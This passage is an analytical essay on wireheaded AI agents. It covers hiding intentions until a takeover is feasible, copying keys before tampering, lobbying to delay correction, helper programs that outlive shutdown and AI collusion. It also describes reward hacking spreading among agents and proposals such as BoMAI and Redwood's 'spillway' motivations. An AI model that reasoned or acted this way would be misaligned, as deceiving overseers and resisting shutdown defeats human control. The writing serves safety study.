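The assumptions about what an advanced agent can achieve turn a motive for expansion into a prediction that the expansion will succeed. One of Cohen's interviewers objected that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agreed that it was hard. He claims only that a sufficiently advanced agent could do it, and he finds it plausible, though unlikely, that such an agent is 80 years away.

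Cohen thinks a takeover is possible because no theoretical argument seems able to rule it out. That is weak evidence on its own, because people fail to rule out many things that never happen. The assumption that the agent would beat weaker opponents is safer, but it is close to a definition. Cohen says it amounts to treating "dangerous AI" as a coherent idea. This part of the argument therefore describes what a sufficiently powerful wirehead would do, but doesn't establish how much power it would need.

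Cohen also doubts that a weaker agent would attempt a smaller catastrophe. If it did anything that looked bad without taking over, people would switch it off, so this would be a poor way to maximise long-term reward. For the same reason, he thinks an agent couldn't just hack its own memory and stop there.

### Power before tampering

If people will undo any tampering they notice, the agent has a reason to delay tampering with its reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that it would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking control. They compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. When the cub grows into a grizzly, it realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hand and loses interest in the tricks.

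Here the agent expands before it wireheads, which reverses the usual order. While its reward channel is still intact, the prospect of tampering with it gives the agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive people. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the reward available after a takeover could be so large that, until then, the agent would pursue reward only to avoid suspicion. It might want control over much of human society and the economy to secure its supply of electricity and spare parts.

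The office robot shows how waiting can pay. Suppose that once the photograph is up, the caretaker has a 1% chance each minute of finding it, and the robot then gets nothing ever again. Suppose also that the robot could spend 30 minutes copying the caretaker's keys while it goes on cleaning, which would reduce the chance to 0.01%. Ignoring the time it takes to put up the photograph, the robot's options are worth:

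| Plan | Value if γ = 0.99 | Value if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean honestly forever | 60 | 6 |
| Tape up the photograph now | about 50 | about 9 |
| Clean while copying the keys, then tape up the photograph | about 89 | about 6 |

The patient robot ranks preparation first, honest cleaning second and immediate tampering last. For half an hour it behaves exactly as an honest robot would, except in what it does with the keys. The impatient robot tapes up the photograph at once, and the caretaker catches it after about 100 minutes on average. If real agents were like this, people would mostly catch the impatient ones wireheading, and it would be a mistake to judge the rest by them.

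While it prepares, the patient robot gives up 0.4 reward for every minute it keeps cleaning, and its owners might replace it before it is ready. The argument therefore doesn't imply that an agent would wait for complete control. It should stop preparing when another minute's delay would lose more expected reward than the extra safety would gain. An agent that expected a newer model to replace it next month might make its attempt early, before it was well prepared.

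Cohen describes a way to catch an agent at this stage. Suppose the designers never give it a reward above 0.9 and have a tool for reading its predictions. If the agent starts predicting that its plan will earn rewards of 1, it expects to tamper, and this can serve as an alarm for the designers to shut it down. Cohen warns against training the agent to avoid setting off the alarm, because it would then learn to fake as much reward as it could without being caught.

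Even a reliable off switch might be used too late. Cohen considers an agent that can't conceive of anyone pressing its off switch, and so does nothing to prevent it. Before anyone saw a reason to press the switch, the agent might have started a helper program to gain power and secure its reward. Switching off the agent would leave the helper running, and the helper might go on guarding the reward channel of a computer that was no longer on.

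### When expansion makes the reward less safe

Besides Cohen's six assumptions, the fortress argument requires that taking more resources always makes a reward safer. This is doubtful, because taking resources from people gives them a reason to attack. An agent with no other use for resources should keep expanding only while each acquisition removes more danger than it creates.

We can put a number on the gamble. Suppose expanding carries a one-off probability p that people destroy the robot in response, and that if it survives, it faces a lower hazard from then on. Expansion is worthwhile if (1 − p) times the value afterwards is greater than the value now, which means

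p < 1 − V(now)/V(after)

With the same formula for value, and again with invented hazards, the largest risks worth taking are:

| Hazard per minute now | Hazard per minute after expanding | Largest acceptable risk if γ = 0.99 | Largest acceptable risk if γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.009% | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | None | 0.0001% | 1% |

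A patient robot in serious danger should accept almost any gamble, because it can expect to last only about a thousand minutes if it stays put. The same robot in a very safe position shouldn't accept more than about a 1% risk of destruction, even in return for perfect safety. The agents with the strongest motive to expand are therefore those that are both patient and threatened. A patient agent that was well hidden might have good reason to stay small.

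Hiding, which Ring and Orseau list among the ways to reach a safe state, then looks like a serious alternative to conquest. It works less well where people are looking. Tyler notes that policing and surveillance are among the main ways societies keep human wireheads rare, and he expects surveillance to become ubiquitous. That would help people find a wireheaded machine while it was still weak. But a search that raised the hazard without finding the machine would move a patient one up the table, towards the desperate gambles.

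A hidden agent also depends on people to keep the electricity on and leave its computer alone. It can tolerate that for a few years, but over a million years somebody will scrap the computer, and hiding won't protect the agent from Cohen's comet. An agent with a very long horizon would eventually have to gain some control over its surroundings, though it could do so slowly and wait until it expected to win.

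Cohen himself gives another reason for restraint. He says that an agent already about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ sure of maximal reward forever would become wary of doing things that nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart. He uses this to explain why the agent wouldn't tinker with its own code, but building a new layer of defenses would also be something nobody has done before. If building it had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the reward, and the reward otherwise had only a one-in-ten-billion chance of failing, the agent shouldn't build it.

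Making a fortune also takes effort, which puts most people off. Cohen replies that it is unclear how to make an agent reluctant to spend energy if it simply picks actions to maximise reward. Subtracting points for energy use wouldn't work, because a faked reward would no longer include the subtraction, so the penalty would have to be built into the planner some other way.

A delay is harder to hide with faked observations, but it matters only if the agent must go without reward while it works. Suppose the robot had to forgo reward to reduce its hazard from one in a thousand to one in a million. The impatient robot would give up at most about eight minutes of reward, and the patient one a little over four days. The patient robot would refuse to wait longer because the original danger would probably destroy it before it finished the work. But once the photograph is up, the robot collects full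 reward while it builds, so it rarely has to give up any.

A large fortress would also need builders and guards, and any helper capable enough to be useful might fail or turn on the agent. If each helper had a one-in-a-billion chance per minute of failing or turning, a thousand of them would add a hazard of about one in a million per minute. With the figures above, that alone would halve the value of perfect safety to the patient robot.

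Cohen doesn't expect other AIs to stop an agent from expanding. He imagines a very advanced agent telling weaker ones that it will take over the world and make sure they all get maximal reward forever, as long as they don't interfere. He sees no reason for them to refuse. Two equally capable agents could also pool resources for defence, since a system for deflecting comets would protect both of their rewards. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect AIs to collude whenever they can achieve their goals more easily at people's expense, although they also discuss conflict between AIs.

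The bargain between equals is plausible because each can punish the other for breaking it, but the offer to weaker agents is harder to believe. After the takeover, the strongest agent would gain nothing by keeping its promise, and the others would go on using energy and might one day become a threat. If it wanted all the energy for its own defense, it should switch them off, and an agent capable enough to be worth recruiting could probably foresee that.

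## Can a wireheaded agent rebuild itself and keep the same goal?

An agent that defended its reward for centuries would outlast its own hardware and have to move to new machines. It would probably also run copies of itself and build helpers to work in places it couldn't reach. Each new machine, copy or helper would take over the job of protecting the reward, so the expansion would continue only if it still had a suitable goal. That goal is surprisingly hard to specify for a wireheaded agent.

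### Guarding the corrupted goal

An agent that judges the future by its present goal protects that goal, even if it came from a fault or an intruder. So the robot that taped up a photograph would treat a caretaker who came to take the photograph down much as an honest robot would treat a vandal.

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues expect an agent that hacks its own motivation system to design the hack so that the agent survives as long as possible. They compare it to a person offered an implant that produces ecstasy but switches off long enough for the person to eat and drink. This is an argument about what a rational agent would do, and it assumes the agent can choose the details of its hack.

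Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update to make its reward function always return the maximum. The manufacturer's next update could undo this, so the agent would have a reason to block updates to its reward function, though it might still install ones that made it faster.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated how far an ideal planner would go to delay a correction. The planner runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop their production, and −2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1. If the planner doesn't interfere, people press the button after six steps. It can lobby to delay this, but then it makes nine cars in that step instead of ten. The planner lobbied whenever lobbying had any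 effect, and when each round of lobbying delayed the button press by 1.5 steps or more, the public never pressed the button during the run.

Holtman's planner is rewarded for real cars, so it hasn't wireheaded. But a wireheaded agent threatened with repair would make the same kind of calculation, and it would lose less reward by lobbying, because time spent lobbying doesn't reduce a faked reward.

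Learning might also change a wirehead's goal. Herd and colleagues point out that people come to value things they once valued only as a means to something else. A Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor, because helping has become rewarding in itself. A wirehead might likewise come to value its defences for their own sake, and keep building them after it had lost the reward they protected.

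A designer can prevent this drift by hard-wiring the goal, but Herd and colleagues argue that this worsens another kind of drift, in which the agent may reinterpret the goal's terms as it learns. An agent built to maximise diamonds, defined as an arrangement of carbon atoms, might misread the definition once it learned about quarks. A wirehead's goal may refer to parts of its own hardware, which an upgrade replaces.

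### Which register counts?

The office robot's reward is a number in a memory register. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a clever learner would notice that each of its past successes put a high value in a particular memory location. While there is only one robot, its experience can't distinguish between the goals of a high number in this register, a high number in any copy's register, and a high total across all the registers. These goals conflict as soon as the robot copies itself.

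*The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) lists eight answers to the question of which future observations a copied agent should count as its own. Two of them lead to clearly different behaviour. A *slot-centred* agent counts only what happens in one slot, roughly a robot body. A *copy-centred* agent gives equal weight to the futures of all its direct copies.

Orseau lets both agents cut their running program out of one body and paste it into another. If both know how their world works, the copy-centred agent moves whenever the new body gives more reward, while the slot-centred agent never moves, however large the reward. A slot-centred wirehead would therefore refuse to leave an ageing computer for a better one, and could only repair and defend the one it had.

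The copy-centred agent becomes reluctant too if the original stays awake for one step after the copying, with a reward of 0, before somebody deletes it. Write R for the reward the copy gets on arrival and R′ for the reward per step of staying put. Copying once is worth

½ × (R + γR′/(1 − γ))

because half of the agent's future ends with nothing. Staying is worth R′/(1 − γ), so the agent accepts only if

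R > R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, the reward on arrival would have to be more than 101 times the usual reward. A wirehead that already receives the maximum can't get a reward that large, so it would accept only if staying put were dangerous enough.

The choice of register matters a lot. Suppose a wirehead has two machines and must choose how to use its resources for the next year. The machines fail independently, and the register on each surviving machine reads 1. The survival rates are invented.

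| Plan | Expected value of the first machine's register | Chance that at least one register reads 1 | Expected sum of all registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap the second machine and use its parts to guard the first, which then survives with 99.9% probability | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Keep both machines and guard each, so that each survives with 99% probability | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1.98 |
| Give up the guards and build a third machine, so that each survives with 90% probability | 0.9 | 0.999 | 2.7 |

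An agent that cares about the first machine's register scraps the second machine. One that needs any register to read 1 keeps two well-guarded machines, preferably far apart. One that values the sum of the registers builds a third machine and would keep building as long as it could. Capping each reward at 1 wouldn't restrain this agent, because the total from a thousand machines could still reach 1,000. A designer would have to cap the sum as well.

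The first goal, "keep this register high", also turns copies into rivals, because in each copy "this register" refers to the copy's own register. The two machines would run identical code, but each would have reason to scrap the other for parts. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* separates having the same trained parameters from sharing the same reward, and a wirehead would need copies that shared its reward to have allies. Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues (2023), in *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study an agent that makes identical copies of itself to do a single task better. That works because the copies share a task, whereas the wirehead's copies would each be maintaining a different register.

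An agent that has to learn about its world may rely on habit to decide whether to copy itself. In Orseau's version of the deletion case for AIXI, the agent doesn't know about slots. It copies itself whenever the new body brings more reward, and it never expects to be deleted, presumably because only the surviving copies have a past to learn from. When he ties a learning agent to a slot and forces it to follow one policy for long enough, it continues with that policy, whether that means always copying itself or never doing so.

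### Helpers that wirehead

*AI will multiply* predicts that AIs will split into many smaller agents rather than simply grow, partly because several simple agents may do the same tasks with fewer resources than one large one. Unlike a copy, a simpler helper doesn't come with its maker's goal, so the maker has to give it one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that an agent may create other optimisers inside itself, deliberately or by accident, and that it has to keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its own goals.

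A wirehead has particular reason to worry about the guards it builds. If it motivates them with rewards, a capable guard could take control of its own reward, as the wirehead did, and would then have no need to guard its maker. This suggests that an expanding wirehead needs helpers that keep stable goals about the outside world instead of wireheading. That inference extends the warning in *Embedded Agency* to a case the paper doesn't discuss, so it needs checking.

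A guard that hacked its reward and fell idle would do little harm. If each guard had a 1% chance per year of doing this, half would have stopped after about 69 years, and the maker could replace them as they stopped. One that kept planning after hacking its reward would be much worse, because it would have its own register to protect and would compete with its maker for energy and materials.

The guards might also fail together. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment in which DeepMind's mathematical agents could message each other and read each other's successful submissions. When one agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system, the exploit spread through the shared library and then through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but then adopted it, and others later challenged the cheating. This was reward hacking on a mathematics task rather than a failure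 of guards, but it shows why a maker shouldn't assume that helpers that communicate will fail independently.

The suggestion is too strong in one respect, though, because the maker could put a helper's reward register in the same building as its own. A helper that hacked its reward would still have a reason to defend the building, at least until it could move its register elsewhere. A slot-centred helper would never want to move its register, so it could guard the building loyally even after wireheading. The maker could also use helpers too limited to discover the hack. These could build fences but probably couldn't run a distant power station unsupervised.

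So a wirehead needs its helpers to have stable goals about the outside world mainly when those helpers are capable and work far away. Long-term expansion would depend heavily on such helpers.

Choosing a goal for its helpers might be easier for a wireheaded agent than for a human designer, since "keep this number at 1" is much simpler than "make people happy". But the agent could still specify the goal badly. A helper that took the goal literally might lock the register at 1 and dismantle the agent's planner, because the planner is the part most likely to change the number. If the agent's own goal counted reward only while it was running, the helper would defeat that goal by shutting the agent down.

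### Proving that a successor is safe

Whatever goal an agent gives its successor, it needs reason to believe the successor will pursue that goal. It can't rely on predicting the successor's every action, because that only works if the successor is no smarter than the agent. *Embedded Agency* uses the term *Vingean reflection* for trusting that a future self will apply its intelligence to your goals when you can't predict exactly what it will do.

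Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013, using agents that act only on proof. They wanted a design that *tiles*, meaning that each agent can approve a successor built like itself, as a floor repeats the same tile. They ran into what they called the *Löbian obstacle*. It arises for a wirehead that acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that an action won't endanger its reward, and that wants to build a successor with the same rule:

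1. The wirehead can prove that its successor will take an action only if the successor has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the wirehead has to conclude that the action really will be safe.
3. It therefore needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, T can prove this principle about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.

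The wirehead can therefore trust its successor only about actions it has already checked itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T can prove L, the caretaker doesn't exist". If T could prove L, it could also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it could prove that the caretaker doesn't exist. T can itself prove that a proof of L would lead to a proof that the caretaker doesn't exist. Now suppose T also assumes that whatever it proves about the caretaker is true. Then T can prove that if L is provable, the caretaker doesn't exist. This is L itself, so T has proved L, and it can therefore prove that the caretaker doesn't exist, which is false. The same argument works for any claim, so a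 system that assumed everything it proves is true could prove anything.

A maker can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. But each generation would then have to be weaker than the last, so later agents would be worse at mathematics, and eventually one would be unable to trust any successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around this. In one, the agent's logic contains a number k whose value the agent doesn't know. The agent trusts its successor's proofs as long as k is above zero, and k falls by 1 with each generation. Someone outside the system can show that k may be as large as we like, but it isn't clear what the agent would take k to mean.

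An agent can also trust its future selves too much. *Embedded Agency* describes a *procrastination paradox*, in which agents that trust their future selves without a reason put a task off forever because a later self can always do it. A wirehead with this fault might never build its defences.

The Löbian obstacle is serious for an agent that requires proof, but it may matter little to other agents. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a different standard for when an agent may assert something, and suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine can rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two that avoid the problem. Critics of this line of research add that engineers routinely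 prove useful facts about programs, even though no general method can do this for every program.

The most direct solution is to stop requiring proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

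Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if only its outward behaviour affects its utility. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a separate later decision.

An agent that makes each choice separately can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, choosing red or green each time, and somebody erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other press to be red, it will press red too. Demski and colleagues' first proof for this kind of agent assumes that such failures don't happen, and they call the agent's resulting belief in its own decisions "bold and unjustifiable". They then replace it with narrower assumptions.

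The proofs assume that only outward behaviour matters, which isn't true for a wirehead. An agent that solders its own reward register to read 1 gets more reward than if it only pretended to, although the two actions look identical from outside. The proofs therefore don't cover an agent deciding whether to make such an edit.

### Small mistakes and slow decay

Everitt and colleagues' theorem on realistic agents assumes that the agent always makes the best choice and knows its environment perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes these assumptions one at a time, with very different results.

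They first consider an agent that chooses imperfectly. An *ε-optimiser* may pick any plan whose expected value is within ε of the best. If the agent can also rewrite itself, the expected value it has lost by step t can be as large as

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything there is to lose. The proof is short. A loss of δ at step t reduces the value of the agent's plan today by only γᵗ⁻¹δ, and the agent tolerates any reduction up to ε. It may therefore adopt a successor that will do terrible things later, as long as "later" is far enough away.

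With γ at 0.99 per minute and ε at 0.1, the limit reaches the full 100 after about 690 minutes, or 11.5 hours. With γ at 0.999999, it takes about 31 years. Making the agent more patient therefore slows the decay but doesn't prevent it.

They then consider an agent that always chooses the best plan but has a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of the world, or a discount factor that is too low. In these cases, being able to rewrite itself does not make the agent's worst case any worse. For example, if the utility function is never wrong by more than ε, the agent never loses more than 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, however long it runs. It still chooses what looks best by its own estimate and rejects any edit that looks worse.

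This suggests that a corrupted goal could be very durable in a careful planner, which will keep the wrong goal through every rewrite once it has acquired it. A careless planner may lose whatever goal it has, including a corrupted one. A careless wirehead would also have little reason to prevent this, since the distant loss is worth at most ε to it now. Its expansion could therefore end because its remote successors had stopped caring about the reward.

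Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. In their model, the agent can rewrite anything at any step and nobody can correct it. They also assume that its utility and beliefs don't depend directly on its edits, which again excludes an agent that edits its own reward. The agent reaches the limit only if it chooses a particularly unlucky successor, whereas many real mistakes would be harmless. An agent that knew it made mistakes might rewrite itself less often, but they point out that its reasoning about this could also contain mistakes.

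*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to Demski and colleagues' work, finds a milder effect from a different kind of error. If an agent mispredicts its own future choices, the error carries into the final result without growing. But the agent is guaranteed to keep its design only if this error shrinks as the agent learns.

### A part that wireheads inside the whole

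An upgrade could also corrupt an agent by improving one of its parts much more than the others. Suppose an agent has separate modules that suggest plans, predict their effects, rate the predicted outcomes and make the final decision. The ratings depend on the real world, so the agent as a whole has no reason to fake anything. But if the decision module became very capable and in effect aimed for high ratings, it might choose actions that would make the rating module give inflated ratings later. It might even rewire the rating module, and would then have a reason to prevent its repair.

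One objection is that a designer would train the decision module to make the best choice now, so it would have no incentive to influence later ratings. Similarly, a prediction module has no use for extra computers, and the rating module would have to approve any plan to acquire them. On this view, a new part that works badly with old ones is an ordinary engineering fault. The objection is convincing if each module's task ends with each decision. It is much weaker if the designer trains the decision module to maximise its total ratings over a long period, because the module is then itself a reinforcement learner.

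The same fault could stop a wirehead from expanding. If it had trained one of its modules to produce high estimates, that module might overwrite the expected return, even though the planner itself would not have changed it.

### Changing the goal to strike a bargain

An agent might also change its goal on purpose. Omohundro's example was an agent that adds a desire for revenge to deter a rival. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) generalize this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, arguing that a rational agent should change its utility function exactly when it expects the change to leave it better off by its current one. In most cases, this will happen only if the agent cares how other agents treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function.

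An agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by replacing it than by only acting as if it had a new one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain who has a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, and who will shoot unless the agent changes its goal. Acting differently would not satisfy the villain, because the scanner would show that the agent still had its old goal.

In the main example, programmers are thinking of switching off a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was strong enough. So it rewrites its utility function to give the programmers' desires the same weight as paperclips, because it will make more paperclips that way than if they switch it off.

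Cohen imagines a bargain between a very advanced agent and weaker ones. A wirehead in the stronger position could use the same method to make its promise credible. If it rewrote its goal to count the others' registers as well as its own, it would want to keep the promise. Suppose it had a 40% chance of securing its reward alone and a 90% chance with the others' cooperation. The change would then be well worth making by its old goal, provided that looking after the others' registers didn't take too many resources from defending its own.

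The weaker agents would have to check that the change was real and permanent. In Miller and colleagues' story, the paperclip maximiser later suspects that its earlier self hid a mechanism to restore the old goal and then erased the memory of doing so. It uses considerable computing power to search for the mechanism, and the weaker agents would have even more reason to search.

How much of its goal an agent gives up depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than everyone else to have no strategic reason to change its goal. They expect an agent with a few powerful rivals to make some changes. Among many equals competing on the edge of survival, they think agents could give up almost all of their original goals and converge on nearly the same one, suited to surviving and influencing each other. A wirehead would have less to give up than a paperclip maximiser,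 since most of what it does already serves its survival. But after enough of these changes, it might still be expanding even though its original register had almost no influence on its decisions.

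## Could a wireheaded agent be satisfied with little?

An agent expands to protect its reward because it expects to lose some if it doesn't. A designer could remove that motive by building an agent that cares only about rewards it will receive before it can affect the outside world. Or the designer could give the agent a desire so modest that people can satisfy it on request, leaving it little to gain by taking more.

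### A sealed room

Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter worked out the first idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent is called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and it runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes of m steps. At step j of an episode, it tries to maximise only

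rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ

There is no discount factor. Every reward left in the episode counts in full, and rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for any steps that remain. If BoMAI persuaded the operator to go out and buy the power company, the rewards it was trying to maximise would already be fixed by the time he reached the street, so owning the company couldn't increase them. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

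BoMAI could still wirehead inside the room, for example by talking the operator into typing a 1 for bad work. It would also have a reason to protect that reward. If it was getting 1 at every step and the operator reached for the button with 40 steps left, it would stand to lose 40 units of reward. But that reason would last only until the end of the episode.

Cohen and his co-authors accept that BoMAI might deceive the operator with a convincing but faulty solution. They think people could fix this by trial and error, because the agent has no ambitions outside the room. For instance, a team of operators could ask it in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal.

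Cohen et al. take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to call off the threat. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves. This works if he knows which of his actions would carry out the threat, but they acknowledge that he might act for BoMAI without knowing it.

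### What the theorem proves

BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it could form a dangerous hypothesis about its reward. After the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in memory. BoMAI might hypothesize that its real reward is whatever number ends up in that memory cell, and consider whether it could trick the operator into leaving and starting a process that would change the number. As with Cohen's proximal and distal models, if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience fits this hypothesis just as well as the hypothesis that its reward is what the operator types.

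The remedy is to make BoMAI biased against the dangerous hypothesis from the start. Each of its hypotheses is a program that predicts observations and rewards. While predicting what happens during an episode, the program can use only a strip of working memory ℓ cells long. Between episodes, it can use as much memory as it likes. BoMAI multiplies the program's initial weight by

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A program that tracks how an action changes the outside world, and how that change affects a reward in the same episode, should need a longer strip than one that tracks only the room. If β is ½ and the extra tracking takes 100 cells, the penalty divides the program's initial weight by about 10³⁰. Experience can't make up the difference as long as both programs predict the same observations.

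Cohen and his co-authors call a hypothesis *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused during that episode. Under their Theorem 5, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0. In theory, a designer could therefore get 99.9% confidence by making the penalty severe enough. From some episode onwards, BoMAI would have no reason to seek power outside the room.

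"Asymptotically" refers to that unspecified episode. The theorem doesn't establish when the episode will come or how BoMAI will behave before then. In a later version of the work, Cohen and colleagues still offer only informal reasons for confidence about the early period. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its reward, and to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees, to make elaborate plans there. That seems likely, especially since people could teach BoMAI this directly, but it isn't part of the proof.

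BoMAI's lack of ambition isn't due to incompetence. A human mentor chooses its actions for some whole episodes, and it calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, while its reliance on the mentor falls toward zero.

The safety proof relies on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among BoMAI's hypotheses. This makes the agent impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.
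- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more working memory than the true one.
- No information leaves the room during an episode, and nobody tampers with the computer.

To support the memory assumption, Cohen and his co-authors looked at a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning programs and found that the better ones used more memory in larger environments. They present this only as a sign that people could test the assumption. The finding doesn't show that the hypotheses BoMAI needs to reject would be the larger ones.

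A designer could copy BoMAI's short episodes without the rest of its design, but much of the safety comes from the room. An agent that acts directly on the outside world during an episode can benefit from gaining power there before the episode ends. BoMAI avoids this by only giving advice, but most developers want AI systems that do more.

### A desire that developers can satisfy

*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a 2026 proposal for language models from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, keeps the short horizon but does not use the room. Redwood thinks developers will probably sometimes reward cheating by mistake. Training then strengthens whatever motive led the model to cheat, which might be a general desire for power. Redwood suggests giving the model a safer motive beforehand, so that training strengthens that one instead.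 This "spillway" motive, named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam, is a desire to score well on the current task.

In training, a model that couldn't get its program to pass the tests might make the program exit early so that the tests were recorded as passed, in order to get the maximum score. In deployment, the developers would tell the model that its score was at the maximum whatever it did. It would then have no reason to fake a pass, and its other motives could lead it to try an honest repair and report failure if the repair didn't work.

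Redwood defines the score as what the developers' scoring function would assign to the work, rather than as a stored number. A student who takes pride in deserving a good grade doesn't lose that pride if the teacher writes down the wrong one. An agent that wants a high score in this sense would gain nothing by editing or guarding a stored number.

The developers in effect make the scoring function "return 1", as the chess program did by exploiting the bug. But this satisfies the model only if it evaluates its work with the current scoring function. A model that still used its training function would try to pass the tests.

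The model must also have no use for a score above 1, believe what developers tell it about scoring, ignore scoring offers from anyone else, and care only about the current task. Redwood's draft text for the model compares the desire to hunger, but points out that people cure meat to have food later. The model isn't supposed to do anything like that with its score.

If the model had no other motive, satisfying this one would leave it as inert as a planner with an overwritten return. The proposal therefore depends on the model keeping some wish to help people throughout its training. Redwood calls this an important uncertainty. A model that mainly wanted a high score could behave well just to get the score whenever developers tested its values, and training then wouldn't improve those values.

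Redwood lists other ways the plan could go wrong. Making score-seeking acceptable might lead the model to cheat earlier and more often. Some cheating might be a reflex, which no promise about the score would affect. The model might also associate its skills with pursuing score and work less hard once it was satisfied. And a model with a single desire might be better at scheming than one with a collection of bad habits.

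### The first experiments

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports a test that the proposal's developers ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. They gave the model programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail that test. The model could see all the tests, and could get full reward by writing a program that just returned the expected answers.

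Before this training, the model read synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a spillway motivation, and then learned from 200 worked examples in which PRISM-4 wanted a score it didn't yet have and decided to cheat. During reinforcement learning, the instructions said that the model's desire for score was unmet. The final test used ten problems the model hadn't trained on, with instructions that said the desire was satisfied.

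The researchers also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling a model during training that it should cheat, in the hope that it won't cheat later without the instruction. The approximate rates of cheating in the final test were:

| Method | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and worked examples | 10% |
| Spillway documents without the worked examples | 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat | 50% |
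| Instruction describing the exact way to cheat | 0% |

The researchers warn that the comparison is unfair to inoculation prompting, because those models had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The worked examples also showed the same kind of cheating the model would later use. In practice, developers who knew in advance how a model would cheat could probably detect and penalise the cheating instead.

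The 10% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model had acquired the intended desire. On simple problems with correct tests, the model still cheated when its instructions said the desire was unmet, although an honest solution would have earned the same score. The researchers attribute this to the worked examples, which never showed an unsatisfied model solving a problem honestly.

Commenters suggested a simpler explanation for the drop in cheating. The model might have learned to cheat under one set of instructions and failed to do the same under another, whatever their content. They proposed using unrelated instructions in training and testing, or changing only a few words between the two. If cheating fell just as far with unrelated instructions, the promise of a full score would explain little of the drop.

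After the worked examples, the model already cheated about 40% of the time when unsatisfied, so the researchers also suggest that it may have had less cheating left to learn from reinforcement learning. Across their 95 runs, models that learned less cheating during that training tended to cheat less in the final test, though there were exceptions. None of the runs gave the model a way to secure its score by force, so they don't test whether a satisfied model would refrain from doing so.

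### Paying an agent to cooperate

Developers might also find that a model already has an unwanted desire that takes little to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying it, as long as nobody catches the AI acting dangerously and doing so doesn't make the AI less useful or more ambitious.

The developers would first have to find out how much is enough to satisfy the AI. They would give it a real task and offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward, S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a gamble. The gamble would have a 99% chance of giving the AI whatever it most wants that they can easily provide, and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. They would adjust S until the AI had no preference between the two. In deployment, they would give it S after every task unless they caught it undermining them.

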